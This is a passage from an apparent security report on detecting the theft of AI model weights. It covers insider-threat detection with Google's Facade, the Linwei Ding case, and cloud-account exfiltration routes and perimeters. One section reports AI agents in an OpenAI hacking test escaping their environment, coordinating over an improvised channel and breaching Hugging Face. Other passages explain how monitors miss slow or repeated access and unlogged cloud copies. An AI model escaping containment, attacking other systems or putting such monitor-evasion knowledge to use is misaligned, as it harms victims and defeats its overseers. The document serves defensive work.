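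When a developer replaces the model on its inference servers, a thief who has copied 70% of the old version must find another copy of it or start again. Unless the developer archives them, checkpoints from an unfinished training run may exist for only a few days, which is too short for slow theft of any one of them. Deleting old copies promptly therefore defends against slow theft and leaves fewer files to guard.

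### A machine-paced intrusion, July 2026

The investigators' figures mostly describe human intruders. But in July 2026, AI agents carried out an intrusion by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face, the victim, describes the detection in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe the technical report in which OpenAI gives its account.

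| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks, over a weekend and the following Monday |
| July 13–16 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
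| July 16 | Hugging Face announces it, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual account activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and that the company recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs covering July 9 to 13. That averages at least 3,500 actions a day. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of them failed.

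Hugging Face credits an anomaly-detection system with discovering the intrusion by connecting several signals. The system uses a language model to separate security alerts from daily noise. This is one of the few public cases in which machine-learning detection caught a real and capable intruder. However, the evidence is the company's own account, which omits how many false alarms the system raises and when the first relevant signal appeared.

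Hugging Face discovered the intruder within about a week of the first logged actions, faster than Mandiant's median of 9 days even for victims that detect the intrusion themselves. But an attacker can move a terabyte in two and a half days at under 5 megabytes per second. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, which are much smaller than a frontier model's weights. If they had reached a large model on a network without an egress cap, detection after several days would probably have been too late.

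Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. That suggests people, rather than software, caused part of the delay. It also means that h varies by day of the week, so a thief who needs only two days can start on a Friday evening.

OpenAI's side of the timeline is less encouraging. It received an alert 11 days before the main attack began, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI learned 23 days after the alert, and only after Hugging Face had gone public, that its agents had attacked the company. Palo Alto Networks describes a similar pattern in its own cases, where the evidence was often in the logs but staff had to assemble it from unconnected sources during the attack.

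In the model, k must therefore include the chance that staff act on the alarm. If they dismiss half of the real alarms, k is half what the detector's sensitivity alone would give, and getting them to act on every real alarm would raise k as much as doubling that sensitivity.

A developer can measure its own response time instead of relying on other companies' dwell times. Mandiant recommends staging realistic attacks and measuring how long the security team takes to detect them and respond. For weight theft, the measurement should run until someone cuts off the transfer, because an alarm alone doesn't stop it. If 8 of 20 staged ten-day transfers finish, the estimated chance of finishing is 0.4, and the formula gives a median time to cutoff of 10 ÷ log₂(1/0.4), or about 7.6 days. Running the test at a second pace would help separate h from k. Some of the transfers should start on a Friday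 evening.

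## Can behaviour monitoring catch an employee who is allowed to handle weights?

The intruders in the previous section were not authorized to be on the network, so a defender could find them even without noticing the transfer. An employee who trains models has a valid account, a reason to open checkpoints, and colleagues who expect them to do so. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover insiders with this kind of access.

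User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) applies anomaly detection to the activity of accounts, machines and programs. The software learns a baseline for each account, or for people in similar jobs, from records of logins, file accesses and downloads. Many published systems rely on counts, such as the number of files someone opened in a day. Counts can expose an employee who downloads every file they can access before resigning, but they are little use against someone who opens one secret document, or whose job requires opening forty checkpoints a week.

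Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade that looks at the context of each access. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe how the system works and how it performed in a staged test.

### How Facade scores one access

Facade uses logs of document access, database table access, and requests to internal websites and services. It describes each resource by the people who have opened it before, and does not use the contents of a document or whether the person viewed, ran or shared it. Each past reader gets a weight in proportion to how often they opened the resource, and the weights add up to 1. If twelve people have opened a checkpoint folder equally often, the folder is described by their twelve usernames, each with a weight of 1/12.

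Facade describes the person in a similar way, mostly through lists of colleagues. It draws these lists from shared meetings, code reviews, the management chain and the cost centre. It also includes the person's type of job and length of employment. Google updates the descriptions daily, so someone who changes teams soon has new colleagues on their lists.

Neural networks then turn each description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The anomaly score is the distance between the two vectors:

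score = 1 − (person's vector · resource's vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Facade scales every vector to length 1 and allows no negative numbers, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Real vectors are long, but this example uses two numbers. If a member of the training team has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the checkpoint folder has (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1 − (0.48 + 0.48), or 0.04. A payroll clerk with the vector (1, 0) would score 0.4 for the same folder.

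Because Facade describes everything in terms of people, it can score a document or an employee that did not exist when Google trained it. But it discards the first access to any resource because there is no history to compare it with. A training run keeps writing new checkpoints of the weights, so Facade would probably not score the first access to each one. A developer could avoid this by treating all the checkpoints from one run as a single resource.

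### Training on harmless logs

Google has few records of insider thefts and expects future ones to look different. It therefore trains Facade only on ordinary logs, which it assumes are almost entirely harmless, and invents suspicious examples by mismatching employees and the resources they opened. If Alice opened a training log and Bob opened a payroll table, the invented pairs are Alice with the payroll table and Bob with the training log. The networks learn to give low scores to real pairs and high scores to invented ones. Google trained them on about 10 billion real accesses from a year of logs, with ten invented pairs for each.

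Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a system trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

lift = P(resource, person) ÷ (P(resource) × P(person))

Lift measures how much more often one kind of person opens one kind of resource than people in general do. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of all accesses at a company is to a checkpoint folder, but 1 in 50 accesses by the training team is. The lift for the training team is 0.02 ÷ 0.0001, or 200. If only 1 in 10 million accesses by payroll staff is to that folder, their lift is 0.001. Because lift divides by how common each kind of person and resource is, neither a rarely opened document nor a person with an unusual job is suspicious in itself.

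Some invented pairs are plausible, for example when the software swaps two colleagues who do the same work. Google tested how much this matters by labelling some real accesses as invented. When these made up 5% of the pairs labelled as invented, detection improved slightly.

### From accesses to people

With billions of accesses a year, even rare scoring mistakes fill the top of the ranking. Facade therefore drops a high-scoring access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason. This filter made little difference for documents, but for requests to internal websites and services it cut the number of harmless events ranked above the first attack events by a factor of more than 20. It assumes that it is much harder for a thief to control several employees than one, so it could hide a theft by colleagues acting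 together.

Facade also scores each person's behaviour over seven days by grouping similar accesses into clusters and adding up the highest score from each. Opening the same sort of secret file fifty times therefore counts roughly once, while opening secrets in five unrelated areas counts five times. This works well against an employee who searches the company for something to sell, but less well against one who steals weights, because returning to the same model every day adds almost nothing to the score after the first visit.

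### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees with an interest in cybersecurity to act as malicious insiders for two weeks. They used their own accounts and looked for secrets outside their normal work in one of four areas: a media platform, a future hardware product, AI research and security research. The AI research targets included source code and model weights. The volunteers chose their own methods but could not take any data out, so the test covers finding weights but not stealing them.

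Investigators matched 980 events to these attacks in logs covering more than 100,000 employees. The table shows what analysts would find if they checked only the highest-scoring events, assuming about 10 billion events a year.

| Share of events checked | Checks per day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 | About 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | Four, all aimed at the hardware product |
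| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Some in three of the four areas, including almost 10% of those aimed at the hardware product |

The paper's best-known result, a false-alarm rate below 0.0003%, is in the top row and applies to the single most conspicuous of 980 events. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that finding one event is enough, because the analyst will then look into the rest of that person's activity. But they consider checking single events too laborious to do all the time, since the top-ranked events are usually unrelated and analysts tire of switching between them.

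Ranking people works better. If analysts investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day for two weeks, skipping anyone they had checked in the past week, they would find 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers. Picking the same number of people, 140, at random from 100,000 employees would find 0.02 of the attackers on average, so the ranking is more than 100 times better than chance. Simpler ways of combining a person's scores, such as averaging or summing them, needed orders of magnitude more investigations to do as well.

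Facade still missed at least 11 of the 15, and analysts would carry out 3,650 investigations a year. If Google had ten real insiders a year who behaved like the volunteers, and Facade found a quarter of them, about one investigation in 1,500 would concern a real thief. The test also assumes that analysts always recognise the attack when they investigate an attacker.

The test favoured Facade, just as Hopper's simulated intruders favoured Hopper, because Google told the volunteers to look outside their own area of work, which is the behaviour Facade detects. The result does not apply to a member of the training team who opens that team's checkpoints.

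### An insider who keeps coming back

Facade avoids one weakness of the traffic baselines described earlier, which have to be updated as traffic changes, so a slow theft can become part of the baseline. In the main test, Google trained Facade on data that ended 90 days before the exercise. Versions up to a year old did about as well at the low false-alarm rates where detection happens. The networks learn which kinds of people use which kinds of resource, and that seems to change slowly. Google keeps the descriptions of the people and resources up to date.

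A patient insider can still exploit those descriptions. Suppose the twelve readers of the checkpoint folder each open it once a day, and the payroll clerk starts doing the same. After a month, the clerk makes up 1/13 of the folder's description, the same share as every other reader, and looks more like a normal reader. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated access lowers the score, though the first access still scores highly. An insider can also change their own description, for instance by arranging meetings with members of the target team. Kantchelian and colleagues think this is risky, because those colleagues may wonder why.

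The theft may also already be in the training data. The researchers tested this by adding the volunteers' attacks to the training logs as if they were normal work. With up to four copies of each event, Facade could still find attacks by checking 1 event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, it had to check 1 in 10,000. At 256 copies or more, it did worse than picking events at random.

Facade keeps one access to each resource per person in any two-hour period, so an employee who opened the same files once every working day for a year would leave about 250 copies of each access in the logs. The comparison is loose, because Google copied all the attacks at once and a single thief would be a much smaller part of the data. But it suggests that an insider becomes harder for a contextual detector to catch the longer they repeat the same access. A running total of outgoing bytes provides more evidence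 each day a theft continues, while Facade is most likely to catch the thief on the day they first open the file.

### Results on the CERT dataset

Most academic researchers studying insider threats cannot use real company logs, so many use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, artificial logs from Carnegie Mellon University. Its creators generated the harmless activity by random sampling, based on assumptions about how often people do various things. Kantchelian and colleagues object that this makes the imaginary employees much more predictable than real ones. People at Google change projects, help other teams and open things out of curiosity, in ways that are very hard to simulate.

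A detector trained on predictable people can learn a narrow picture of normal behaviour and raise few false alarms in testing, but many more in a real company. Even the published false-alarm rates are often around 1%. At that rate, Google's 10 billion events a year would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

Facade was tested on realistic logs, but Google cannot share them, so nobody outside the company can check the results or run a rival method on the same data. Google has published the model's code, so another company could train the model on its own logs. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade uncovered several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use, including early reconnaissance, but they give no count.

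### Access that fits the job

Facade's main limitation, according to Kantchelian and colleagues, is that it cannot detect malicious actions that look the same as a person's everyday work. This makes it unsuitable for catching an employee who steals files relevant to their own job. Google relies on other defences against such theft.

Facade should do better against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, a threat Google also designed it for. The outsider doesn't know what that employee normally reads and has to explore. Facade therefore suits the early part of a weight theft, when an intruder or a curious employee from another team is searching for the models, but a thief on the team that works with those models doesn't need to search.

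### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was by an employee with authorised access. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job authorised him to see confidential information about the company's data centres, including their hardware, their software and the AI models they supported. He used that access to take technical documents rather than weights.

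| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| November 24, 2023 | He presents his own AI company to investors in Beijing |
| December 2 | He uploads more files to a second personal account while in China |
| December 8 | A Google investigator questions him, and he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
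| December 26 | He resigns |
| About December 29 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |

Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network. Ding copied the contents of documents into new files before uploading them. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, 2026). Google also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and a mismatch would alert its security team. While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days.

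The indictment does not explain how Google noticed the upload of December 2. Google found the other uploads 587 days after the first one, almost five times Mandiant's median for espionage cases. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along. Investigators had a reason to look on December 8, but they did not search the logs until three weeks later, after an outside event. In between, Ding copied the stolen secrets to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the copying to less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement.

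Facade had been in use for about four years when Ding began. No public source shows whether it raised an alarm. Going by its design, much of his reading would have scored low, because the documents were about the systems he and his colleagues worked on. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors. If so, the scores would have been lower still. The suspicious part was that the files went to personal accounts, which Facade does not cover.

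Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the conviction on August 20, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), removing all seven espionage counts and leaving the seven for theft. He ruled that the evidence did not establish that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads to benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

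On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine is $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

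Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with a large security staff and a system built to detect insider threats.

### How much Ding took

Reports of the case give very different amounts, partly because they count different things. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that a prosecutor spoke of over 14,000 files at the trial.

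| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Unique confidential files uploaded | U.S. Department of Justice, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same, in the later indictment | U.S. Department of Justice, February 2025 |
| 14,000 files or pages | Everything transferred | Bloomberg Government (files), Infobae (pages) |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential pages containing trade secrets | U.S. Department of Justice, January 2026 |
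| 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors said were trade secrets | Bloomberg Government |

The figures are consistent if 14,000 is the number of pages. The 1,000 files would then average about 14 pages each, and the 105 documents, which total 2,000 pages, would average about 19. If 14,000 is the number of files, Ding transferred 14 times as many as the indictment counted, which is possible if most were duplicates or not confidential. The count rose from 500 to 1,000 files between the two indictments, but both cover the same uploads over the same dates, so prosecutors probably identified more of the files as confidential in the meantime.

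The theft involved little data. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, which is probably an overestimate, the 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. Spread over the 346 days of the main uploads, that is about 4 megabytes a day, too little for any detector that counts bytes to pick out.

### How weights differ from documents

The defender's main advantage against an employee with legitimate access is the size of the weights file. At Ding's pace, stealing a terabyte would take nearly 700 years, and stealing a 15-gigabyte model would take about 10. To finish in a useful time, an insider would have to send data far faster than Ding did, and a running total or an egress cap applies to them whatever their job.

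Weights also have fewer readers than most documents. Facade is good at working out which of about 100 million resources each of more than 100,000 people might reasonably open. A weight store is simpler, because a list of permitted accounts already catches anyone who isn't on it. If 20 people are on the list, a system like Facade has little to distinguish them by, because they share managers, meetings and code reviews, and they all appear in each checkpoint's history. Any of them could open any checkpoint and get a low anomaly score.

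A small group does make it practical to ask people what they are doing. If each of the 20 opens weights by hand five times a week, a colleague would have 100 uses to check. Spending two minutes confirming that each one belongs to a real experiment would take a little over three hours a week. Google could not do this for 10 billion events. The check depends on the colleague taking it seriously, and Ding's colleague was willing to scan Ding's badge for him.

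### Jobs that read weights without a person

Most reads of weights come from automated jobs, such as a test program that loads each checkpoint to measure how good the model is. These jobs run under service accounts. An employee who controls such a job can use it to read the weights, and the access log then shows only routine activity by the service account.

Facade does not cover service accounts. It describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers, which a service account does not have. Kantchelian and colleagues think their training method might be adapted to such accounts, but they say that how to describe the accounts well is an open question.

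A developer could partly solve this problem by recording who started each job and who last changed its code, much as Hopper traced a chain of logins back to the employee who began it. A test program's reads of the weights would then count as reads by those people. Someone outside the training team who changed the program last night would get a high anomaly score, but a team member who changes it every week would not.

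Programs are also more regular than people, so a simple measurement, such as how much data a job writes, can be very sensitive. If a test program reads a 1-terabyte model and normally writes 5 megabytes of results, a job that copies the whole model writes 200,000 times as much as usual, and one that copies a thousandth of it still writes 200 times as much. A careful thief might add only 1 megabyte to each job's output, but at 500 jobs a day, stealing the whole model would take about five and a half years. A rule that flags unusually large outputs needs exceptions for jobs that legitimately write large files, such as those that convert a model to another format, and a thief would prefer to hide in one of those. If there are only a few kinds of these jobs, staff can review each one.

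AI agents are harder to monitor than ordinary programs. Their work varies as much as a person's, so a fixed ratio of data written to data read does not fit them, and they have no colleagues for Facade to compare them with. Kantchelian and colleagues list them as an unsolved case alongside service accounts. Attributing an agent's actions to the person who started it is a reasonable first step, as long as the record of that person is kept when one agent starts another. In the incident described in Anthropic's August report, the company's monitoring did not cover the helper agents. An agent can also open more files in an hour than its owner does in a month, which would quickly distort the owner's history and every file's list of past readers.

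### The cost to staff

Facade uses records of whom each employee meets, whose code they review and what they open. Google takes these records only from its own corporate systems. It excludes personal accounts, general browsing and meetings that staff have marked private, and it builds its descriptions of people only from information that is public inside the company. The logs of what each person opens are more sensitive, and Google will not release them to outsiders. Google also checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among the people Facade flags, though Kantchelian and colleagues do not name the categories. Employees can read how the method works, but the trained model and its data stay private. This openness seems fair to staff, but it also lets an insider learn, for example, that repeated access lowers a score.

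Almost all of these investigations are of innocent people. Ten a day is 3,650 a year, enough to cover up to one in 27 employees in a workforce of 100,000. In practice, fewer people would probably be investigated, some of them repeatedly. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a person's rank changes little from one day to the next, and someone whom analysts have cleared can come up again a week later. An employee whose job is to help many different teams could be investigated often. In a team of 20 that handles weights, one investigation a week would mean that each member is investigated two or three times a year on average.

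Whether staff accept this probably depends on what an investigation involves. Google's first investigation of Ding consisted of a conversation and a signed statement. That approach is easy on an honest employee, but it missed his theft. Searching an employee's past uploads is more intrusive, but Google already had those records and would have found the theft three weeks sooner by searching them. A developer that mainly wants to protect its weights can also collect much less data than Google does. It can log every read of the weight store and every transfer out of it without keeping records of anyone's meetings.

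## Does the theft cross the monitored network boundary?

Logging every transfer out of a weight store is harder when the store belongs to a cloud provider. A developer can measure traffic between its machines and the internet, but the provider can copy data from one customer's account to another's without using that link. Egress caps and volumetric detectors on the link would miss such a copy.

Customers manage their cloud storage through the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, copying and sharing resources. Suppose an intruder has taken over an administrator's account at an AI developer and has also opened an ordinary account with the same provider. With a control plane request of at most a few kilobytes, the intruder can give the second account permission to read a backup containing a terabyte of weights. The provider then copies the backup between its own storage machines,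 and none of it passes through the developer's servers or internet connection.

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its entry *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) warns that a defender who looks for large transfers out of the cloud may not be looking for transfers to another account in the same cloud.

The size of the weights no longer helps the defender, because a request to share a terabyte is no bigger than a request to share a small text file. The thief also has no reason to go slowly. If the provider copied 1 gigabyte per second, the terabyte would take about 17 minutes, much less than the two hours an analyst needed to investigate an alarm in the earlier example.

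### What the provider's logs record

Cloud providers keep two main kinds of log. A control-plane log records changes to resources, such as a new backup or a new rule about who may read a folder. A data-access log records reads and writes of the data in those resources.

| Provider | Control-plane log | Data-access log for stored files |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon) | On by default | Off by default, and costs extra |
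| Google Cloud | Always on | Off by default |
| Azure (Microsoft) | On by default | The customer has to turn it on |

AWS's *Log data events for S3 buckets with sensitive data* explains that the default log does not capture reads of individual files, and recommends turning on data event logging for any storage that holds critical data. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* states that customers cannot disable the log of administrative changes. Google Cloud's data-access logs are off by default for everything except some services of BigQuery, a database product.

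These defaults make sense for most customers. AWS's *Logging data events* describes data events as often high-volume. An inference server that loads a 1-terabyte model in 100-megabyte pieces makes 10,000 reads, so 50 servers restarting together would add half a million log entries. But AWS lets customers choose which resources to log, so a developer can record every read of its weight store without logging its other files.

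Analysts can also miss a theft by searching the wrong log. AWS's searchable history of recent events omits all file reads and some changes to whole storage areas, according to *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. An analyst who finds no reads there therefore can't tell from the search whether someone copied the weights. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to dismiss alerts after this kind of empty search.

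Customers can also exempt chosen accounts from Google's logs, and Google suggests doing so for internal testing accounts. An AI developer would be most likely to exempt the test program that loads every checkpoint, because its routine reads fill the log. The logs would then not record any theft through that program's account.

### Kinds of route

The table lists the main ways data can reach an outside account, most of them from MITRE ATT&CK's entry. A snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment, which companies use as a backup.

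| Route | Log that records it | On by default? | What a detector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a snapshot or backup with an outside account | Control plane | Yes | Who asked, and which account got access |
| Changing a storage policy to admit outsiders | Control plane | Yes | Which accounts the new policy admits |
| Setting up automatic copying to an outside account | Control plane | Yes | The destination, from the set-up request |
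| Reading through a link that works for anyone who has it | Data access | No | The reader's address and the amount read |
| Writing to an outside account with a company identity | Data access | No | The destination and the amount written |

The first three routes produce very few records, but each record names the account that made the request and usually the account that benefits. In 2021 Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, staged the theft of a snapshot to another account, and *Aws Snapshot Exfil* provides the resulting AWS log entries. A developer's control-plane log would record such a theft, but a developer that never checks the log would miss it.

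The last two routes produce the kind of evidence a volumetric detector needs, if the customer has turned on the log. Few customers make much use of that log. Expel, a company that monitors other companies' systems, uses Google's data-access logs to investigate alerts but not to generate them.

The last route can also use a private endpoint, which connects a customer's cloud network to the provider's storage service without using the internet. Developers add these endpoints so that machines with no internet access can load their files, but the same storage service also holds other customers' files. Mooney's *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, explains that many endpoint policies check who is making a request but not where the data is going. Under such a policy, a thief on a compromised machine inside the network can write data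 to an outside account.

An egress cap can slow a thief who moves the weights through the developer's own machines, provided that the meter is on the connection between those machines and the provider's storage. A meter at the internet gateway would miss this traffic. But the storage service can also copy files directly to another account on request. The cap does not slow that copy, because only the request crosses the metered connection.

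### Three thefts from cloud accounts

ATT&CK's entry mentions intruders who backed up a victim's cloud machines and moved the backups to their own accounts. The copy of the entry in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* cites the July 2018 US indictment of officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accused them of copying the Democratic National Committee's cloud systems this way in 2016.

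A better-documented case involves a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501. The victim was a large company that had divided its systems among separate Azure tenants, which are independent customer environments. According to Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025), the group gained the highest administrative role in one tenant and made itself owner of all the storage there. It opened private storage to the internet, copied the contents to its "own infrastructure", deleted the originals and many of the backups, and then demanded a ransom.

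MITRE ATT&CK lists the case as an example of copying within one cloud, although Microsoft does not say whose cloud the data went to. Either way, the data left directly from Azure's storage service, so it would not have passed through a monitor on the company's office network.

Microsoft does not say how much data the group took, how long the copying lasted or what first alerted the company. The ransom message is the first event in its account that the victim must have noticed. Microsoft lists alerts that its own products can raise at nearly every stage, including one for storage that suddenly becomes public and one for an unusual amount of data leaving it, but does not say whether any of them went off. Only one tenant had Microsoft's software for monitoring individual computers, and the group checked whether a computer ran it before doing anything conspicuous. Those checks suggest that the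 gaps in coverage mattered, although Microsoft sells the software and so has an interest in pointing them out.

The third case concerns Snowflake, a company that hosts its customers' databases. Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024) reports that Mandiant had notified about 165 organisations that criminals might have accessed their data. The criminals had signed in with stolen passwords. TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* reports that they compressed the data they wanted and stored it on rented servers and on MEGA, a file-storage service. The data went there from Snowflake's cloud without passing through the customers' networks.

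Mandiant learned of the thefts in April, when it obtained information about stolen database records and traced them to one customer's Snowflake account (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake became aware of the activity on May 23, at least three weeks after it began. The thieves were advertising the data on criminal forums, so someone was likely to notice it.

Neither Microsoft's account nor these reports credit an anomaly detector with the discovery. The signals that led to it are unlikely to help an AI developer, because a government that steals weights will not advertise what it stole or send a ransom note.

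### One request is too few for a baseline

Suppose the first section's detector counts requests to share the weight store with an outside account, and there has never been one. The average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the first such request has a score of 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Someone has to decide what the software should do then, and the sensible decision is to raise an alarm, which is a rule that would have worked without the baseline.

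Even a few legitimate requests make the baseline less useful. If the developer shares something with a partner three times a year at random, the chance of at least one such request in any given month is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. A month with one request is therefore normal, and a thief needs only one. The running total from the section on slow theft does not help either, because it works only when a theft continues for days.

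The important detail is which account got access. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Establish Accounts*, attackers set up their accounts largely outside the victim's view, so the thief's account will have no history for a contextual detector to assess. A new partner's account has no history either, so someone has to check the account number against the developer's contracts to tell them apart.

In this invented example, a developer's staff and software send 100,000 control-plane requests a day, and one theft happens each year. The staff update access permissions for the weight store 200 times a year, and five of those updates give access to a legitimate account that is not on the approved list.

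| Method | Events examined per year | False alarms per year | Precision if it catches the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector on all requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 million | 3,650 | 0.03% |
| Rule that flags access for any unapproved account | 200 | 5 | 17% |

The rule does better in this comparison partly because it checks fewer events. A learned detector limited to the same 200 changes would also raise few false alarms, but it would have little training data and would still lack the list of approved accounts.

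Alarms alone are too slow for this kind of theft. If the copy takes 17 minutes and the response takes three hours, even a perfect alarm would leave the developer responding after the weights had been copied. Withdrawing the outside account's permission at that point doesn't bring them back. The developer is better off refusing the request automatically. If it refuses one of 200 requests a year by mistake, an engineer will be somewhat annoyed and have to send an email.

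### Bans and perimeters

AWS recommends that customers set up a data perimeter, which *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines as organisation-wide rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. The rules are deliberately coarse and supplement the finer permissions that decide which employee can open which folder. They apply even when someone sets those permissions wrongly. AWS explains that if a researcher accidentally opens a checkpoint folder to everyone, the organisation-wide rules still keep outsiders out.

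A perimeter needs several rules because each one covers only some of the routes.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only company identities may read company storage | Storage policies that admit outside accounts | A thief using a company identity |
| Company identities may use only company storage | Writing weights to an outside account | Accounts on the list of exceptions |
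| Company storage accepts requests only from expected networks | Links and stolen passwords used from elsewhere | A thief already on the network |
| Nobody may share snapshots outside the company | Snapshot sharing | The other routes |
| Outside accounts may not use the company's encryption keys | Reading an encrypted copy | An identity that can already decrypt the weights |

A developer can easily forget to ban snapshot sharing. Mooney shows that this needs a separate ban because the AWS condition for confining identities to company storage does not work for snapshot sharing. An endpoint policy doesn't help, because a thief with stolen credentials can send the sharing request from outside the developer's network.

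Encryption adds a second barrier, because a thief who obtains an encrypted snapshot also needs permission to use the key. One Cloud Please, a specialist blog, describes an organisation-wide policy that denies outside identities access to both the stored data and the keys. But an inference server has to decrypt the weights each time it loads them, so a thief who controls one can read the weights without any key of their own. Protection then depends on the rules that limit where the server can write.

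Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls, which puts a perimeter around Google's storage and other services. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists it as a control against copying data to another account. For Azure, Microsoft recommends using private endpoints, turning off public access to storage, and setting policies that prevent insecure storage settings.

Few organisations seem to use organisation-wide data perimeter policies. Mooney cites a 2025 Datadog report which found that about 40% of organisations use data perimeters, mostly by attaching a policy to each storage area separately. Fewer than 1% of that 40% use the recommended organisation-wide policies, or fewer than 1 in 250 organisations overall. Policies on individual storage areas are easier to defeat, because anyone with the right permission can replace one, and a new storage area may start without any.

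The AI developers with the most valuable weights may well do better than average, but none of the providers' documentation shows how customers configure their accounts.

### Who can lift the ban

A sharing ban is a control-plane setting, so an intruder with enough authority can remove it. Storm-0501's victim had locked some resources and made some data undeletable for a set time, which caused many of the group's deletions to fail. The group then removed several of these protections and continued deleting, although a few held. These protections were designed to prevent deletion rather than copying, but a sharing ban has the same weakness if storage administrators can also change it.

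AWS separates these roles to some extent. A company's central management account can impose policies that administrators of its other accounts cannot override. But Mooney warns that these policies do not bind the management account itself, so it needs the strictest protection. A developer could keep its weights out of that account, allow only a handful of people to sign in to it, and require two of them to approve any change.

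Changes to a ban should be as rare as requests to share the weights, so a rule suits them too. The developer can also raise an alarm whenever the ban blocks a request. Mooney recommends checking that blocked attempts appear in the logs, since an attempt is suspicious even if it fails. These alarms are the best ones for the defender because the weights are still in place when the analyst starts work.

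Learned detection is more useful for finding the intruder before any request to move the weights. In the Storm-0501 case, for example, Microsoft reports that the intruders took over the account that copies user records between the company's own directory and the cloud. This account normally does the same few things from the same address, so Microsoft advises investigating any departure from that pattern. A contextual detector could learn the pattern from the logs without anyone writing it down, as it could for many other service accounts. The case also included failed sign-ins to the cloud from several company devices in turn, which a detector could flag as unusual for that account.

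Learned detection also helps when the rules don't block a theft. If a thief uses an approved identity to write weights to an approved partner's account, no ban applies, and the evidence is how much the identity read and whether it usually reads that much. Only the data-access logs contain this, so a developer that leaves them off loses learned detection on the route where it has the fewest other defenses.

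### Weights with several cloud partners

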